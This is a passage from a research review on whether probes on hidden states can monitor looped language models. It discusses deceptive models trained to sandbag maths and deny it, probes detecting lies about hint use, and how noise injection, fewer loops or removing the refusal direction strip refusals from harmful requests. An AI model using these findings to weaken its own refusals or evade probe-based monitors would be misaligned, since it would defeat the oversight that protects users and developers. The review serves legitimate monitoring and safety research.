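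To label whether the hint changed the answer, Mirtaheri and Belkin ran each question with and without it and called a run "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted choice. Probes on the last layer, applied before any reasoning, predicted motivated runs with an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.82. A harder task was to tell whether a model that gave the hinted answer would also have given it without the hint. On this task, probes applied before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small language model that read the full written trace. Probes applied after the reasoning could still detect the hint's influence in the final hidden state, although the written reasoning in these runs concealed it. They beat GPT-5-nano clearly for Qwen and Gemma and narrowly for Llama.

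### Reasoning kept and removed

*Telling FIBS* changed the written record directly. The researchers found questions on which a model gave the same answer ten times out of ten, then told it that an answer key marked a particular choice as correct. Sometimes the model switched to a choice it didn't believe and argued for it. The researchers then appended a question such as "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?", to which "Yes" is a lie only if the model had switched. They supplied the reply "Yes" or "No" and compared the probe's scores for each.

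They ran this test on three Nemotron-3 models and Kimi K3, once with the original reasoning left in the conversation and once with it deleted. Keeping the reasoning raised the AUROC for every probe on every model, although the gain on Kimi K3 was negligible for the two probes that read many tokens. Some of the improvement may come from the wording of the reasoning, which named the hint in 98–100% of the deceptive cases and 60–74% of the honest ones. A detector that only checked whether the hint was mentioned would have an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.70.

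Deleting the reasoning also removes the hidden states that the model computed while writing it, because the model processes the shortened conversation from scratch. The experiment therefore measures how much the written reasoning contributes to the signal in later states, and can't show whether a signal faded during the reasoning. Probes often worked well without the reasoning. For example, the transformer probe scored close to 1 on all the Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters.

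Adding an example of the behaviour to the conversation made the most difference for a model trained to do badly on maths questions and to deny it. When the conversation contained only the denial, the transformer probe's AUROC was 0.63. It rose to 0.93 when the researchers put a maths question and the model's deliberately poor answer in the previous turn, without the reasoning behind the answer. AUROC also rose for each of the other seven hidden-goal models, mostly by much less. The researchers suggest that the maths model may not have represented itself as having the hidden goal until the conversation included an example of the behaviour.

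Written tokens can have this effect because they stay available to every later token. If the current state no longer holds some information, the model can retrieve it from earlier tokens, and a monitor can combine readings from all the positions. A loop writes no tokens between passes, so a carry loop could make a recovery like the one in the hint experiment only if the information survived somewhere in the hidden states. A re-read loop can recover information from the prompt, but it has no comparable record of what the model computed in earlier passes.

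## How hidden states change from loop to loop

Because a looped model applies the same layers repeatedly, its hidden state can reach a point where further loops hardly change it. A signal still present at that point will survive however many more loops run, so any erasure has to happen earlier. Most re-read loops reach such a point quickly, but Ouro, the best-known carry loop, does not.

### Fixed points

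Blayney and colleagues ran four looped models for 128 loops on 256 school maths problems and measured how far each state was from the final one. Huginn, Parcae and a Llama model that other researchers had converted to a re-read loop all approached their final states within a few loops, but Ouro-1.4B kept drifting. Without a system prompt, only about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens did not reach a fixed point, for example because they cycled through a repeating series of states. A long system prompt describing a persona raised the share to 0.14%.

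A settled loop still changes the state within each pass. Suppose the loop has two layers, $B_1$ and $B_2$, and has reached a state $X'$ with $B_2(B_1(X')) = X'$. Write $Y' = B_1(X')$ for the state halfway through. Then

$$B_1(B_2(Y')) = B_1(B_2(B_1(X'))) = B_1(X') = Y',$$

so $Y'$ is also a fixed point, and it can be far from $X'$. Each layer settles at its own point and the state moves around the same circuit on every pass. A probe fitted after one layer may therefore fail after the next, even in a fully settled model. At any single layer, though, the late loops all present the probe with nearly the same vector, so its score should no longer depend on the loop number.

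Tokens in the same text converge after different numbers of loops. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* counts a token in Huginn as converged once every further loop changes its state by less than 2%. Some later tokens converged in fewer loops than earlier ones, and position in the text was only weakly related to the number of loops needed (a rank correlation of 0.14). A monitor that reads every token at loop 8 will therefore read some states that have converged and others that are still changing.

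Olszowiec and colleagues applied a looser test to eight models. They measured how far the state moved from one loop to the next, and counted a token as settled if the last few steps were less than a quarter as long as the first few. Nearly all tokens settle in the three re-read loops and in LoopUS, a carry loop with a built-in smoothing step. More than 90% of tokens also settle in Ouro-2.6B, but fewer than 20% do in Ouro-1.4B.

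The result for Ouro-2.6B doesn't mean that it has a fixed point, because steps can keep shrinking without the state converging. Olszowiec and colleagues ran Ouro for six loops, which gives five steps. If those steps had lengths 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, the last would be a fifth of the first and the token would count as settled. But if the pattern continued and every step pointed the same way, the state would drift arbitrarily far, since the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Blayney and colleagues found that Ouro-1.4B's steps also shrink to a low level over many loops, although the state never converges.

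### Why re-reading the prompt stabilises the state

Blayney and colleagues looped 12-layer models with random weights to separate the effect of the design from the effect of training. None of the designs was stable unless the loop re-read the prompt on every pass, which stabilised most of them. The exception was the arrangement of normalisation steps that Ouro uses. Ouro's drift may therefore come from both this arrangement and the lack of re-reading.

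The contraction example explains part of the effect. With the prompt term added on each pass, its state levelled off because each pass kept only a fraction $\rho = 1/2$ of the old state. If $\rho$ were 1, as in a residual connection, the state would keep growing. In a re-read loop, a learned matrix mixes the old state with the prompt, and Blayney and colleagues show that a common way of initializing this matrix tends to put the equivalent of $\rho$ below 1.

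They also tested this by training 140-million-parameter versions of Parcae in which a single number $\rho$ replaced the matrix that carries the old state forward. Training used 8 loops on average and never more than 16. With $\rho = 0.25$, the model behaved the same way at 128 loops as at 16. With $\rho = 1$, the state kept growing, attention patterns drifted, and next-token prediction worsened outside the trained range.

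This stability makes monitoring harder, because $\rho$ below 1 also tends to shrink what earlier passes added to the state.

### No consistent compression valley

Looped models don't consistently show the compression valley found in ordinary transformers. If the valley reflected a general tendency of computation to discard detail, looped models should show it too, perhaps more strongly with each pass. Blayney and colleagues measured the same matrix-based entropy and found that in Parcae and the converted models it follows the pattern of ordinary models with similar designs. Huginn's entropy has no recognisable pattern, while Ouro's changes substantially from one loop to the next and doesn't follow that of an ordinary counterpart.

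Blayney and colleagues attribute the difference to normalisation. Huginn rescales the residual stream at every layer, which prevents the very large first-token vector behind the valley from forming. Ouro rescales it after every loop, which removes the vector each time. When they disabled the feed-forward network that produces this vector in the converted Llama model, the model's attention patterns also stopped resembling those of an ordinary model.

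Huginn provides indirect evidence on whether low entropy helps probes. Blayney and colleagues trained a linear probe at every layer of every loop to pick the right answer to multiple-choice science questions from the state averaged over all tokens. In Huginn, accuracy rose steeply over roughly the first ten loops and then levelled off. A state can therefore become easier to read without a dip in entropy.

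### Early decisions and later refinement

Olszowiec and colleagues applied each model's own output layers after every loop to find when each answer token is decided, meaning the most likely token never changes afterwards. They also checked how well each loop predicts the next token of the prompt. In the table of their results, the ranges cover three sets of prompts, and the figures for decided tokens are averages over four. The last column is the log loss on prompt tokens after the last loop divided by the log loss after the first, so values above 1 mean looping made the predictions worse.

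| Model | Loops run | Tokens that settle | Answer tokens decided at loop 1 | Log loss, last loop ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 6 | 10–19% | 80% | 0.73 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 6 | 40–62% | 76% | 1.05 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 6 | 93–96% | 89% | 0.80 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 6 | 86–92% | 85% | 1.22 |
| LoopUS-1.7B | 20 | 100% | 33% | 0.48 |
| Parcae-1.3B | 8 | 100% | 88% | 0.92 |
| Huginn-0125 | 16 | 98–99% | 33% | 0.63 |
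| Rec-OLMo | 16 | 100% | 88% | 0.96 |

In six of the eight models, the first loop settles at least three quarters of the answer tokens, and later loops mostly increase the model's confidence in them. In Ouro, Parcae and Rec-OLMo, 73–88% of the total change in output probabilities comes after the token is settled. LoopUS settles nearly all tokens by the second loop. Only Huginn settles them gradually, taking 8 to 11 loops to reach 90%. Its small loop may be part of the reason. In a one-loop run, a token passes through only 8 layers in Huginn, compared with 14 in Rec-OLMo and 24 in Parcae.

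Harder problems didn't noticeably change any of this. The number of times the leading token changed differed by less than 0.08 per token between the easiest and hardest levels of a set of maths problems. Attention heads also kept their roles from loop to loop in all eight models.

Only the Thinking models, which are versions of Ouro tuned to write out their reasoning, got worse overall at predicting the prompt. Their log loss was 5% higher after the last loop than after the first in the smaller model, and 22% higher in the larger one. In the smaller model, looping changed predictions from right to wrong for 9.1% of prompt tokens and from wrong to right for 7.0%. In the larger model, the figures were 6.3% and 3.9%. In Huginn, by contrast, log loss fell by 37%, and looping changed predictions from right to wrong for only 2.5% of tokens and from wrong to right for 19.1%.

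The Thinking results are weak evidence that the later loops lose information about the prompt. The test measures how well a state predicts the prompt's next word, and a state can predict that word badly while still holding every word before it. These models had learned to write reasoning, so the later loops may prepare for that rather than for continuing a question. Overconfidence also explains some of the increase in log loss, because log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily and the gap between confidence and accuracy widened in both models. The final measurement came after six loops, two more than Ouro had in training, but the extra loops can't explain everything, since the Thinking models were most accurate at the first or second loop on three of the five sets of prompts.

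Reading the intermediate loops may help a monitor. For 3–11% of prompt tokens, an earlier loop predicted the right token but the last loop didn't. A majority vote over the loops never beat the best single loop, so using the extra information would require a trained classifier.

### Adding noise at the start of the loop

Olszowiec and colleagues also added random noise to the state that enters the loop and compared the model's answers with those it gave without noise. They scaled the noise relative to the length of the state. Random noise in thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to the original vector, so with noise of equal length, the noisy state has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with the original. With noise four times as long, the similarity is about 0.24.

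The carry loops broke down as the noise increased. When the noise was as long as the state, Ouro's answers stayed largely on topic. At twice the state's length, Ouro-1.4B still wrote mostly fluent text but refused only 25% of safety-related requests, down from 73%. Olszowiec and colleagues read 73 answers in which a refusal had disappeared. Only 12 complied with the harmful request, while 24 answered a harmless misreading of it, often with one word changed, and 25 started reasoning but never reached an answer. At four times the state's length, every carry model produced either broken text or fluent but unrelated text. They call the latter "prompt amnesia", because the noise had erased the prompt from the only place where the loop kept it.

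In the re-read loops, adding noise with fifty times the norm of the hidden state barely changed the rates of broken, on-topic and refusing answers, but it did change individual answers. Huginn's answers had a word-level similarity of 0.63 to the originals. At the two highest noise levels, 14 of its 90 original refusals disappeared and 15 new ones appeared.

The experiment added noise in different places in the two kinds of model. In Ouro, it added noise to the embedded prompt. In Huginn, Parcae and Rec-OLMo, it added noise to a starting state that was already random and left the encoded prompt intact. The experiment shows where each design stores the prompt, but not that a carry loop erases a prompt without added noise, or that a re-read loop would still work if the encoded prompt were damaged. It is also weak evidence on whether re-reading protects refusals, because Huginn refused only 7%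 of the safety-related requests to begin with and the other two re-read models about 1%.

LoopUS suggests that states can settle without forgetting. Its states settle on every token, yet the distance between the noisy and the clean run grew nine- to tenfold over its loops. If settling meant that all states converged on the same point, the distance should have shrunk. But the growth may partly reflect differences in the generated text, because Olszowiec and colleagues averaged the distance over generated tokens, and the two runs were often producing different text by then. The same problem affects the re-read loops, where the distance shrank by 2% to 29%, much less than expected if the starting noise simply faded away.

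### Facts that become readable

Predictions of the next token say little about what else a state contains. Massoli and colleagues measured something closer to a monitor's task, which is how well a decoder can recover a particular fact after each loop. They trained small looped models on invented biographies of 20,000 to 100,000 people, each with a birth city, university, employer, major and birth date. Their models applied an 11-layer block four or eight times. At each loop, they fitted a linear map from the hidden state to the model's frozen output head and calculated the readable bits,

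$$M(t) = H_0 - \mathrm{CE}(t), \qquad H_0 = \log_2 K.$$

Here $K$ is the number of values a fact can take, and $\mathrm{CE}(t)$ is the average log loss in bits when the decoder predicts the fact after loop $t$. With 200 possible cities, $H_0$ is 7.64 bits. A decoder that always gave the right city a probability of one half would have a log loss of 1 bit, so 6.64 bits would be readable. The score is zero if the decoder does only as well as a uniform guess, and negative if it is confidently wrong.

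The formula resembles usable information, but $H_0$ describes the process that generated the facts rather than the people in the test. Birth dates come from a source with 16.04 bits of entropy, but the dates of 7,000 people can't have more than $\log_2 7000 = 12.77$ bits. Massoli and colleagues therefore treat $M$ as a measure of prediction and don't equate it with mutual information.

In the eight-loop models, facts gradually became readable. With 20,000 people, an average of 2.32 bits per fact were readable after the first loop and 8.93 after the last. With 100,000 people, the average began slightly below zero and ended at the same 8.93. The more facts a model had memorised, the later they became readable. Readability reached 95% of its final value after about 3.9 loops with 20,000 people and 6.7 with 100,000. For people whose biographies the model had never seen, the decoder was worse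 than a uniform guess at every loop, so it wasn't guessing the facts from the names.

This is a growth in usable information only, since the name in the prompt and the fixed weights already determine the person's city.

The gradual schedule depends on training. These models had received feedback only on their final loop. When Massoli and colleagues trained eight matching models with feedback at every loop and a separate normalisation step for each loop's output, nearly all the information was readable after the first loop. This fits Ouro, which gets feedback at every loop and decides early, and Huginn, which gets feedback only on its final output and decides late. But Parcae and Rec-OLMo decide early without feedback at every loop, so feedback can't be the only factor.

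Over the loops, differences between people accounted for less of the variation between hidden states, and differences in the facts accounted for more. Massoli and colleagues wrote six paraphrases of the text for each of 1,000 people. They calculated how much of the variation came from differences between people and subtracted the share that a random grouping would explain. This score fell from 0.81–0.83 after the first loop to 0.66–0.76 after the last. The corresponding score for the facts rose to between 0.05 and 0.17, depending on the number of people.

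The fall in identity structure is smaller than it looks. With six texts per person, a random grouping explains about 0.17 of the variation, so the adjusted score can't exceed about 0.83. Identity therefore accounts for nearly all the variation after the first loop and still for about 83–93% after the last. The rest is variation between paraphrases of the same text. As its share grows, the score falls even if the differences between people stay just as large, so the decline isn't evidence that the model forgets who the text is about. Retrieving facts doesn't explain the decline either, because the score fell similarly for people the model had never seen.

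### Huginn's uneven layers

Massoli and colleagues fitted a new decoder at every loop. A fixed decoder can give a very different impression, as Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* when they applied two fixed decoders to Huginn. The first was the logit lens. The second, which they call the coda lens, passes the state through Huginn's last two layers before applying the output head. They ran Huginn for 16 loops on 100 arithmetic problems such as (9 + 8) × 2 and looked at the five most likely tokens after each of the four layers in the loop.

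With the logit lens, many of the top tokens after the first three layers were numbers, but almost none were after the fourth. In one example, the fourth layer gave words such as "unity" and "friendships". The coda lens found numbers in nearly 100% of cases at the fourth layer and almost none at the first two. The numbers therefore persisted into the next loop, even though the logit lens showed almost none after the fourth layer. Both the next loop and the closing layers use the state after the fourth layer, and Lu and colleagues suggest that this gives it a different format.

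The format of the hidden states varies much more within each loop than between loops. Wang and Reid fitted their linear maps separately for different loops in Huginn and found that maps covering the same layers were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9991. A direction that works at one layer is therefore a good candidate for the same layer several loops later. In Ouro, the format also changes within the loop. Training rewards a readable prediction at the end of every pass, and Wang and Reid found that the output head's prediction at that point matched the final prediction on up to 92% of tokens, compared with only 71% one layer earlier. According to Blayney and colleagues, the early layers of the next pass then convert the state out of this token-like format.

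Lu and colleagues also checked whether Huginn reaches an intermediate result before the final answer, such as 6 before 7 in 2 × 3 + 1. Across 67 arithmetic problems that Huginn answered correctly, the intermediate result and the final answer moved up the ranking together in the early loops, with no clear stage at which the intermediate result came first. Around the sixth loop, the two swapped places in most examples, which Lu and colleagues did not explain.

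### Intermediate results that fade

Intermediate results can be present in a hidden state even when the output head doesn't show them. Massoli and colleagues studied two small models that other researchers had trained to follow chains of memorised facts. Each query gives a starting entity and a list of relations, much like asking for the city of the employer of someone's mother, and the model must output only the last entity. Linear probes could decode the intermediate entities, which appeared in the right order over the loops. When Massoli and colleagues applied the output head to the same models' hidden states, the head's top choice was the starting entity or one of the earlier intermediate entities in at most 6.7% of chains. A search like that of Lu and colleagues could therefore miss intermediate results that a trained probe would find.

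Earlier entities stayed decodable after later ones appeared in R6, which always ran six loops in training, but faded in R_dyn, which ran between two and eight. Training with variable depth may have taught R_dyn to clear out old results, but R_dyn had also learned chains of up to 22 steps, against 13 for R6, and had trained for 5,388 passes through its data, against 1,015. Longer chains alone could cause the fading if the hidden state has limited room for entities.

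A second comparison suggests how much these differences can matter. The released R_dyn reached its answers in fewer loops than R6, but most of that advantage disappeared when Massoli and colleagues retrained both kinds of model and compared them after the same 13-step stage. The retrained variable-depth models were at most one loop faster on short chains and up to one loop slower on the longest. The evidence that earlier entities fade comes from the released models, so the cause of the fading remains open.

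R6 kept information about how it had reached the current entity, but the rest of its computation depended on the entity itself and hardly at all on that history. When Massoli and colleagues replaced the state at one position with a state from another query, in which the model had reached the same entity by a different route, the final answer stayed the same in more than 98% of cases. When they instead inserted part of a state that represented a different entity, the answer usually changed to match that entity.

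In *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show more directly that training determines whether such results last. They trained small re-read loops to simulate simple machines. A machine has a few possible states, and each input symbol moves it to a new state and produces an output. The prompt contained the machine's rules and up to 32 symbols, and the model had to give the state and output after each symbol. It learned to process one symbol per loop, so the answer for the eighth symbol appeared at loop 8.

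When training rewarded only the answer for the last symbol, that answer was always right at loop 32, but accuracy fell to 61% one loop later and 22% by loop 64. The answers for earlier symbols had faded even sooner, and the model never had all 32 answers right at loop 32. It had still computed the earlier answers correctly. When Zhou and colleagues swapped the state at the eighth position for one from another input, every later answer followed the other input's course in all 237 test pairs, in each of ten models.

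Zhou and colleagues made the answers last by rewarding one randomly chosen answer per training example instead of always rewarding the last one. The last answer was then still right at loop 64 in 99.8% of cases, and all 32 answers were right in 96%. Both versions received the prompt again at every loop, so that alone didn't preserve the results the model had computed from it. These scores come from the model's own output heads, which behave like a reused probe. A newly fitted probe might still have found some of the faded answers.

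To improve retention, Song, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *StateLoop*, gave each token a second vector that persists across loops, with a learned gate that controls how much of it to keep. This improved next-token prediction, especially in models trained with more loops. One explanation is that an ordinary loop loses information that would have been useful later, but the second vector also gives the model more room to compute.

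The type of signal a monitor is meant to detect therefore matters more than the number of loops. Features of the prompt are the most likely to survive, especially in a re-read loop, and Massoli's carry loops also kept a person's identity to the end. Information that the output requires tends to become easier to read, at least up to the trained number of loops. Intermediate results that the model no longer needs are the most likely to be lost, and these would include a harmful option that the model considers and rejects. The harmfulness of a request is a feature of the prompt, so probes for harmful requests should be among the last to fail.

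## Probing looped models for harmful requests

Azizi and colleagues tested this prediction in October 2026 by training a new probe after each of Ouro's loops to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The probes' scores rose slightly from the first loop to the last. Earlier safety evaluations of looped models had scored only the final answers, as Olszowiec and colleagues point out, so this test is the most direct evidence on whether loops erase the signal a monitor relies on. Its main weakness is that harmful requests often contain telltale words, which a probe could detect even if the model had not evaluated whether the request was harmful.

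### Probe scores after each loop

Azizi and colleagues probed Ouro-1.4B, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking and Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. They ran 150 harmful and 150 harmless prompts through each model and saved the last token's hidden state after every loop. The prompts came from three public collections. JailbreakBench matches its harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, XSTest includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, and AdvBench supplied only harmful requests.

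They split the prompts into five groups of 60, trained a probe on four groups, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every group. Testing on unseen prompts is essential with so little data. A hidden state in these models contains 2,048 numbers, so a linear probe could almost certainly fit the 240 training examples perfectly even if the labels were random.

The probe's average AUROC rose from 0.960 after one loop to 0.982 after all four in Ouro-1.4B, from 0.967 to 0.986 in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, and from 0.982 to 0.989 in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. Each test group holds 30 harmful and 30 harmless prompts, which make 900 pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt. In Ouro-1.4B, the probe therefore scored the harmless prompt above the harmful one in an average of about 36 pairs per group after one loop and about 16 after four.

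These gains are small, since scores typically varied by about 0.01 between test groups. But all three models improved, mostly by the second loop, and no score fell by more than 0.002 after that. A single position can take in information about the prompt from other positions, so the increase is consistent with the data processing inequality.

### The refusal direction moves

Azizi and colleagues also computed a refusal direction at each loop. They averaged the hidden states for the prompts that the model refused and subtracted the average for those it complied with:

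$$u_k = \bar h^{(k)}_{\text{refused}} - \bar h^{(k)}_{\text{complied}}.$$

They compared each $u_k$ with the full-depth direction $u_4$ using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They also used $u_4$ as a fixed probe on the states from earlier loops. The table gives the results and how often each model refused requests at each depth.

| Model | Loops | New probe, AUROC | Full-depth direction, AUROC | Cosine with full-depth direction | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
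|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 1 | 0.960 | 0.880 | 0.412 | 66.4% | 40.0% |
| | 2 | 0.981 | 0.945 | 0.801 | 71.6% | 15.1% |
| | 3 | 0.983 | 0.960 | 0.982 | 84.6% | 12.0% |
| | 4 | 0.982 | 0.963 | 1 | 88.7% | 15.0% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 1 | 0.967 | 0.887 | 0.486 | 30.6% | 17.3% |
| | 2 | 0.987 | 0.965 | 0.910 | 70.5% | 6.2% |
| | 3 | 0.988 | 0.969 | 0.989 | 85.7% | 7.2% |
| | 4 | 0.986 | 0.971 | 1 | 87.3% | 4.6% |
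| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 1 | 0.982 | 0.966 | 0.842 | 59.6% | 13.3% |
| | 2 | 0.988 | 0.985 | 0.965 | 86.2% | 6.1% |
| | 3 | 0.988 | 0.986 | 0.996 | 88.1% | 6.5% |
| | 4 | 0.989 | 0.986 | 1 | 88.5% | 5.0% |

In Ouro-1.4B after one loop, a newly fitted probe scored 0.960, while the direction fitted at full depth scored 0.880. Both used the same hidden states, so missing information can't explain the difference. Part of the signal lay along other directions, and refitting the probe recovered it.

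Movement explains only part of the gap. Even at full depth, the refusal direction scored 0.019 below a new probe, because subtracting two averages doesn't generally give the most accurate classifier. That leaves movement to explain about 0.06 of the 0.08 gap in Ouro-1.4B, a similar amount in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, and only about 0.01 in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking.

The cosines make the change look larger than it is for a monitor. If the states within each class varied equally in all directions, a probe with a cosine of 0.412 (an angle of 66 degrees) to the best probe would have an AUROC of about 0.76, but Azizi and colleagues measured 0.880. Some of the drift may also come from how the direction is defined. The model refuses different prompts after one loop than after four, so the averages may cover different groups of prompts.

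By the same measurements, the refusal direction changed much more across the layers of Qwen3-1.7B, an ordinary transformer. Halfway up, it had a cosine of only 0.115 with the final direction, compared with 0.80 to 0.97 in the Ouro models after half of their loops. At that layer of Qwen3-1.7B, the final direction scored 0.854, while a new probe scored 0.975. Sharing weights probably keeps the direction more stable, because the same layers read and write the state on every pass. Reusing a probe across loops therefore seems less risky than reusing it across distant layers of an ordinary model, at least after Ouro's first loop.

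### Refusal weakens with fewer loops

Reducing the number of loops changed the models' behaviour far more than it changed the probe scores. With two loops instead of four, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking kept 89% of its accuracy on school maths problems, and its probe score stayed almost the same. But the share of harmful requests it gave real help with rose from 3.8% to 20.5%. In Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, going from four loops to one raised that share from 3.5% to 34.4%.

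These figures exclude broken text. Filtering it out removed 62% of Ouro-1.4B-Thinking's one-loop answers to harmful requests but 4% of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking's, so the larger model's results are better evidence at one loop. As a check that didn't require generated answers, Azizi and colleagues compared the probability of a complying sentence with that of a refusal. The comparison confirmed the weakening in both 1.4-billion-parameter models but showed no effect in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking.

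Removing the refusal direction from the hidden states at full depth tests whether it causes refusals. In Ouro-1.4B, this cut the refusal rate on harmful prompts from 95% to 13% and raised the rate of harmful help from 5% to 85%. Refusals fell much less in the other models, from 98% to 75% in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking and from 95% to 89% in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, so most refusals in those models don't depend on this one direction.

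Adding the full-depth direction at one loop had mixed results. In Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, it raised refusals of harmful requests from 32% to 91% and of harmless ones from 49% to 69%. The refusal gap, which is the rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones, rose from −0.17 to +0.22. A random direction of the same length also raised the gap, to −0.05, so some of the improvement may come from simply disturbing the state. In the other two models, adding the refusal direction raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests by similar amounts.

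Azizi and colleagues conclude that a shallow model already has the information about harmfulness, but that the direction that turns it into a refusal has not yet settled. Their evidence is that Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, whose direction settles earliest, also keeps the largest share of its refusal gap at one loop. The two smaller models don't fit the pattern. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking has a higher one-loop cosine than Ouro-1.4B (0.486 against 0.412) but keeps less of its refusal gap (16% against 36%). With only three models, the evidence for the proposed link is at most suggestive.

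Azizi and colleagues simulated using a perfect probe at the first loop to run more loops on harmful requests. Their router was given the true label of every prompt and could choose one depth for harmful requests and another for harmless ones. In Ouro-1.4B, the router's refusal gap stayed close to that of a fixed depth with the same average number of loops. The depth at which the model behaves correctly varies from prompt to prompt and can't be determined from the label alone. Ouro's own exit gate doesn't help either, since it stops at nearly the same loop for both kinds of request.

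Training was more effective. Standard safety training, which scores only the answer after the last loop, made Ouro-1.4B refuse 98% of harmful requests at one loop, but also 87% of harmless ones. When Azizi and colleagues instead scored the answer after a randomly chosen loop for each training example, the model still refused 98% of harmful requests but only 59% of harmless ones. Over three repetitions, the gap between the two refusal rates at one loop averaged 43 percentage points with random depths and 7 with standard training. Their explanation implies that the refusal direction now settles earlier, which could be tested by measuring it in the retrained models.

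*Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) took a different approach, called SafeBridge. It gives each of Ouro's later loops a few weights of its own, which rescale and shift the output of every layer, and lets at least one later loop read the state saved after loop 2. Training then rewards safe answers after loops 2, 3 and 4. On plain harmful requests, the share of harmful answers, averaged over all four depths, fell from 29% to 4% in Ouro-1.4B and from 30% to 5% in Ouro-2.6B. Averaging a standard training objective over all the loops worked no better than applying it in the usual way. Because SafeBridge gives each later loop its own scaling, a probe trained at one loop may transfer less well to the next, which would make monitoring harder.

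### Ouro's own safety analysis

Zhu and colleagues, who developed the Ouro models, had already found that increasing the number of loops from one to eight made the models' answers to harmful requests less harmful, although training had used only four loops. They gave the models 330 such requests and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate the harmfulness of each answer.

To find out why, Zhu and colleagues took 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions that all began with "How to" and plotted Ouro-1.4B's last-token states. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. The two groups moved further apart with more loops, and most of the harmful questions that received unsafe answers lay near the boundary between the groups. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model may give unsafe answers because it has difficulty telling harmful questions from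 harmless ones.

A plot of this kind can hide a signal that a probe can read, so this result may be compatible with the finding that a probe can distinguish harmful from harmless requests after one loop. Suppose harmful and harmless states differ by 1 along one direction, where random variation has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the topic of the question moves the state by about 10 along two other directions. The plot would show the topics, and the harmful and harmless groups would overlap, but a linear probe would have an AUROC above 0.999. Later loops might therefore enlarge a difference that was already readable. Zhu and colleagues' plot shows that harmfulness comes to account for more of the overall variation between states. This fits the probe results, but it doesn't measure how accurate a monitor would be.

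### The input baseline

The most serious objection to studies of this kind comes from Fatima, whose probes scored perfectly on the input embedding as well as at every loop. The experiment used a looped model with only 2.3 million parameters and a task whose input sometimes leaked a way to earn the reward. Probes also had an AUROC of 1.0 on the model before reinforcement learning on the task, and a single bit recording whether the input contained the leak scored 0.99. Fatima concluded that the loops gave a monitor no information beyond what was in the input, and that every study of probes across loops should include an input baseline.

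Azizi and colleagues' probe scores start after the first loop, so they don't show how much a classifier could learn from the words alone. A fair baseline would average the embeddings of all the tokens in the prompt or count how often each word appears. The input embedding at the last position contains only the last token, which may be the same closing marker for every prompt. If so, a probe on that embedding would score 0.5, and even a wording cue found after the first loop would appear to be something the model had computed.

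Experiments on ordinary models suggest that wording alone is often enough to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier on counts of words and short phrases, without any language model. It was usually more than 95% accurate, compared with 94–98% for probes on the first layer of a language model and 98% or more for probes on the last layer. Probes also worked about equally well on models with and without instruction tuning, much as Fatima's probes worked on the untrained model.

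Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful content of each request but kept its structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread", for example. The probes correctly classified only 8–37% of these harmless prompts, flagging the rest as harmful. Rephrasing the same harmless prompts raised accuracy to 83–100%. Probes trained on one collection of harmful prompts also missed more than half of the requests in AdvBench. When asked directly, the language models classified nearly all the original prompts correctly, so the probes had failed to use a distinction the models could make.

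Probes could rely on wording more easily in these tests than in Azizi and colleagues' test. These tests mostly compared harmful requests with ordinary instructions, which differ in topic and style, whereas JailbreakBench and XSTest include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In Qwen3-1.7B, a new probe had an AUROC on Azizi and colleagues' prompts of 0.878 a quarter of the way up the layers and 0.975 halfway up, which suggests that the model must do some processing before a probe can reliably separate the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. But the AdvBench requests had no harmless counterparts, so their distinctive phrasing could have helped the probes.

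The objection seriously weakens any claim that loops create a better signal for detecting harmful requests, because the small rise in AUROC could reflect wording that has become easier for the probe to read. It is less of a problem for the claim that loops don't erase the signal. If a request's wording shows that it is harmful, and a probe still detects this after four loops, that information has survived the extra computation. It is uncertain whether the result applies to signals that aren't apparent from the wording.

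The removal experiment addresses part of the objection. In Ouro-1.4B at full depth, the refusal direction separates harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.963, and removing it eliminates most refusals. At least some of the signal along that direction therefore affects the model's behavior, rather than being an unused trace of the prompt's wording. The evidence is much weaker for the Thinking models, where removal had less effect. To measure how much information a hidden state adds beyond the prompt's wording, a researcher could compare a probe that receives only the input baseline with one that also receives the hidden state, as Hewitt and colleagues did for grammar.

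Fatima also identified three classes of exploit for which probing the loops should reveal something that the input does not. Zhu and colleagues give an example, unrelated to safety, of a property that Ouro has to compute. They asked the 1.4-billion-parameter model whether pairs of questions from Quora had the same meaning. Probes on the state at the end of a loop predicted that loop's answer well, but probes on the state one loop earlier did not predict it reliably. The answers after loops 2 and 4 agreed on only 361 of 1,000 pairs.

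Ouro is a carry loop, so the earlier states at all positions together determine the later answer. Those states therefore contained the information, but the probe couldn't use it from the state it read. A monitor for a decision the model hasn't made yet could fail in the same way, even while a monitor for harmful requests works from the first loop.

### High scores and greater depth

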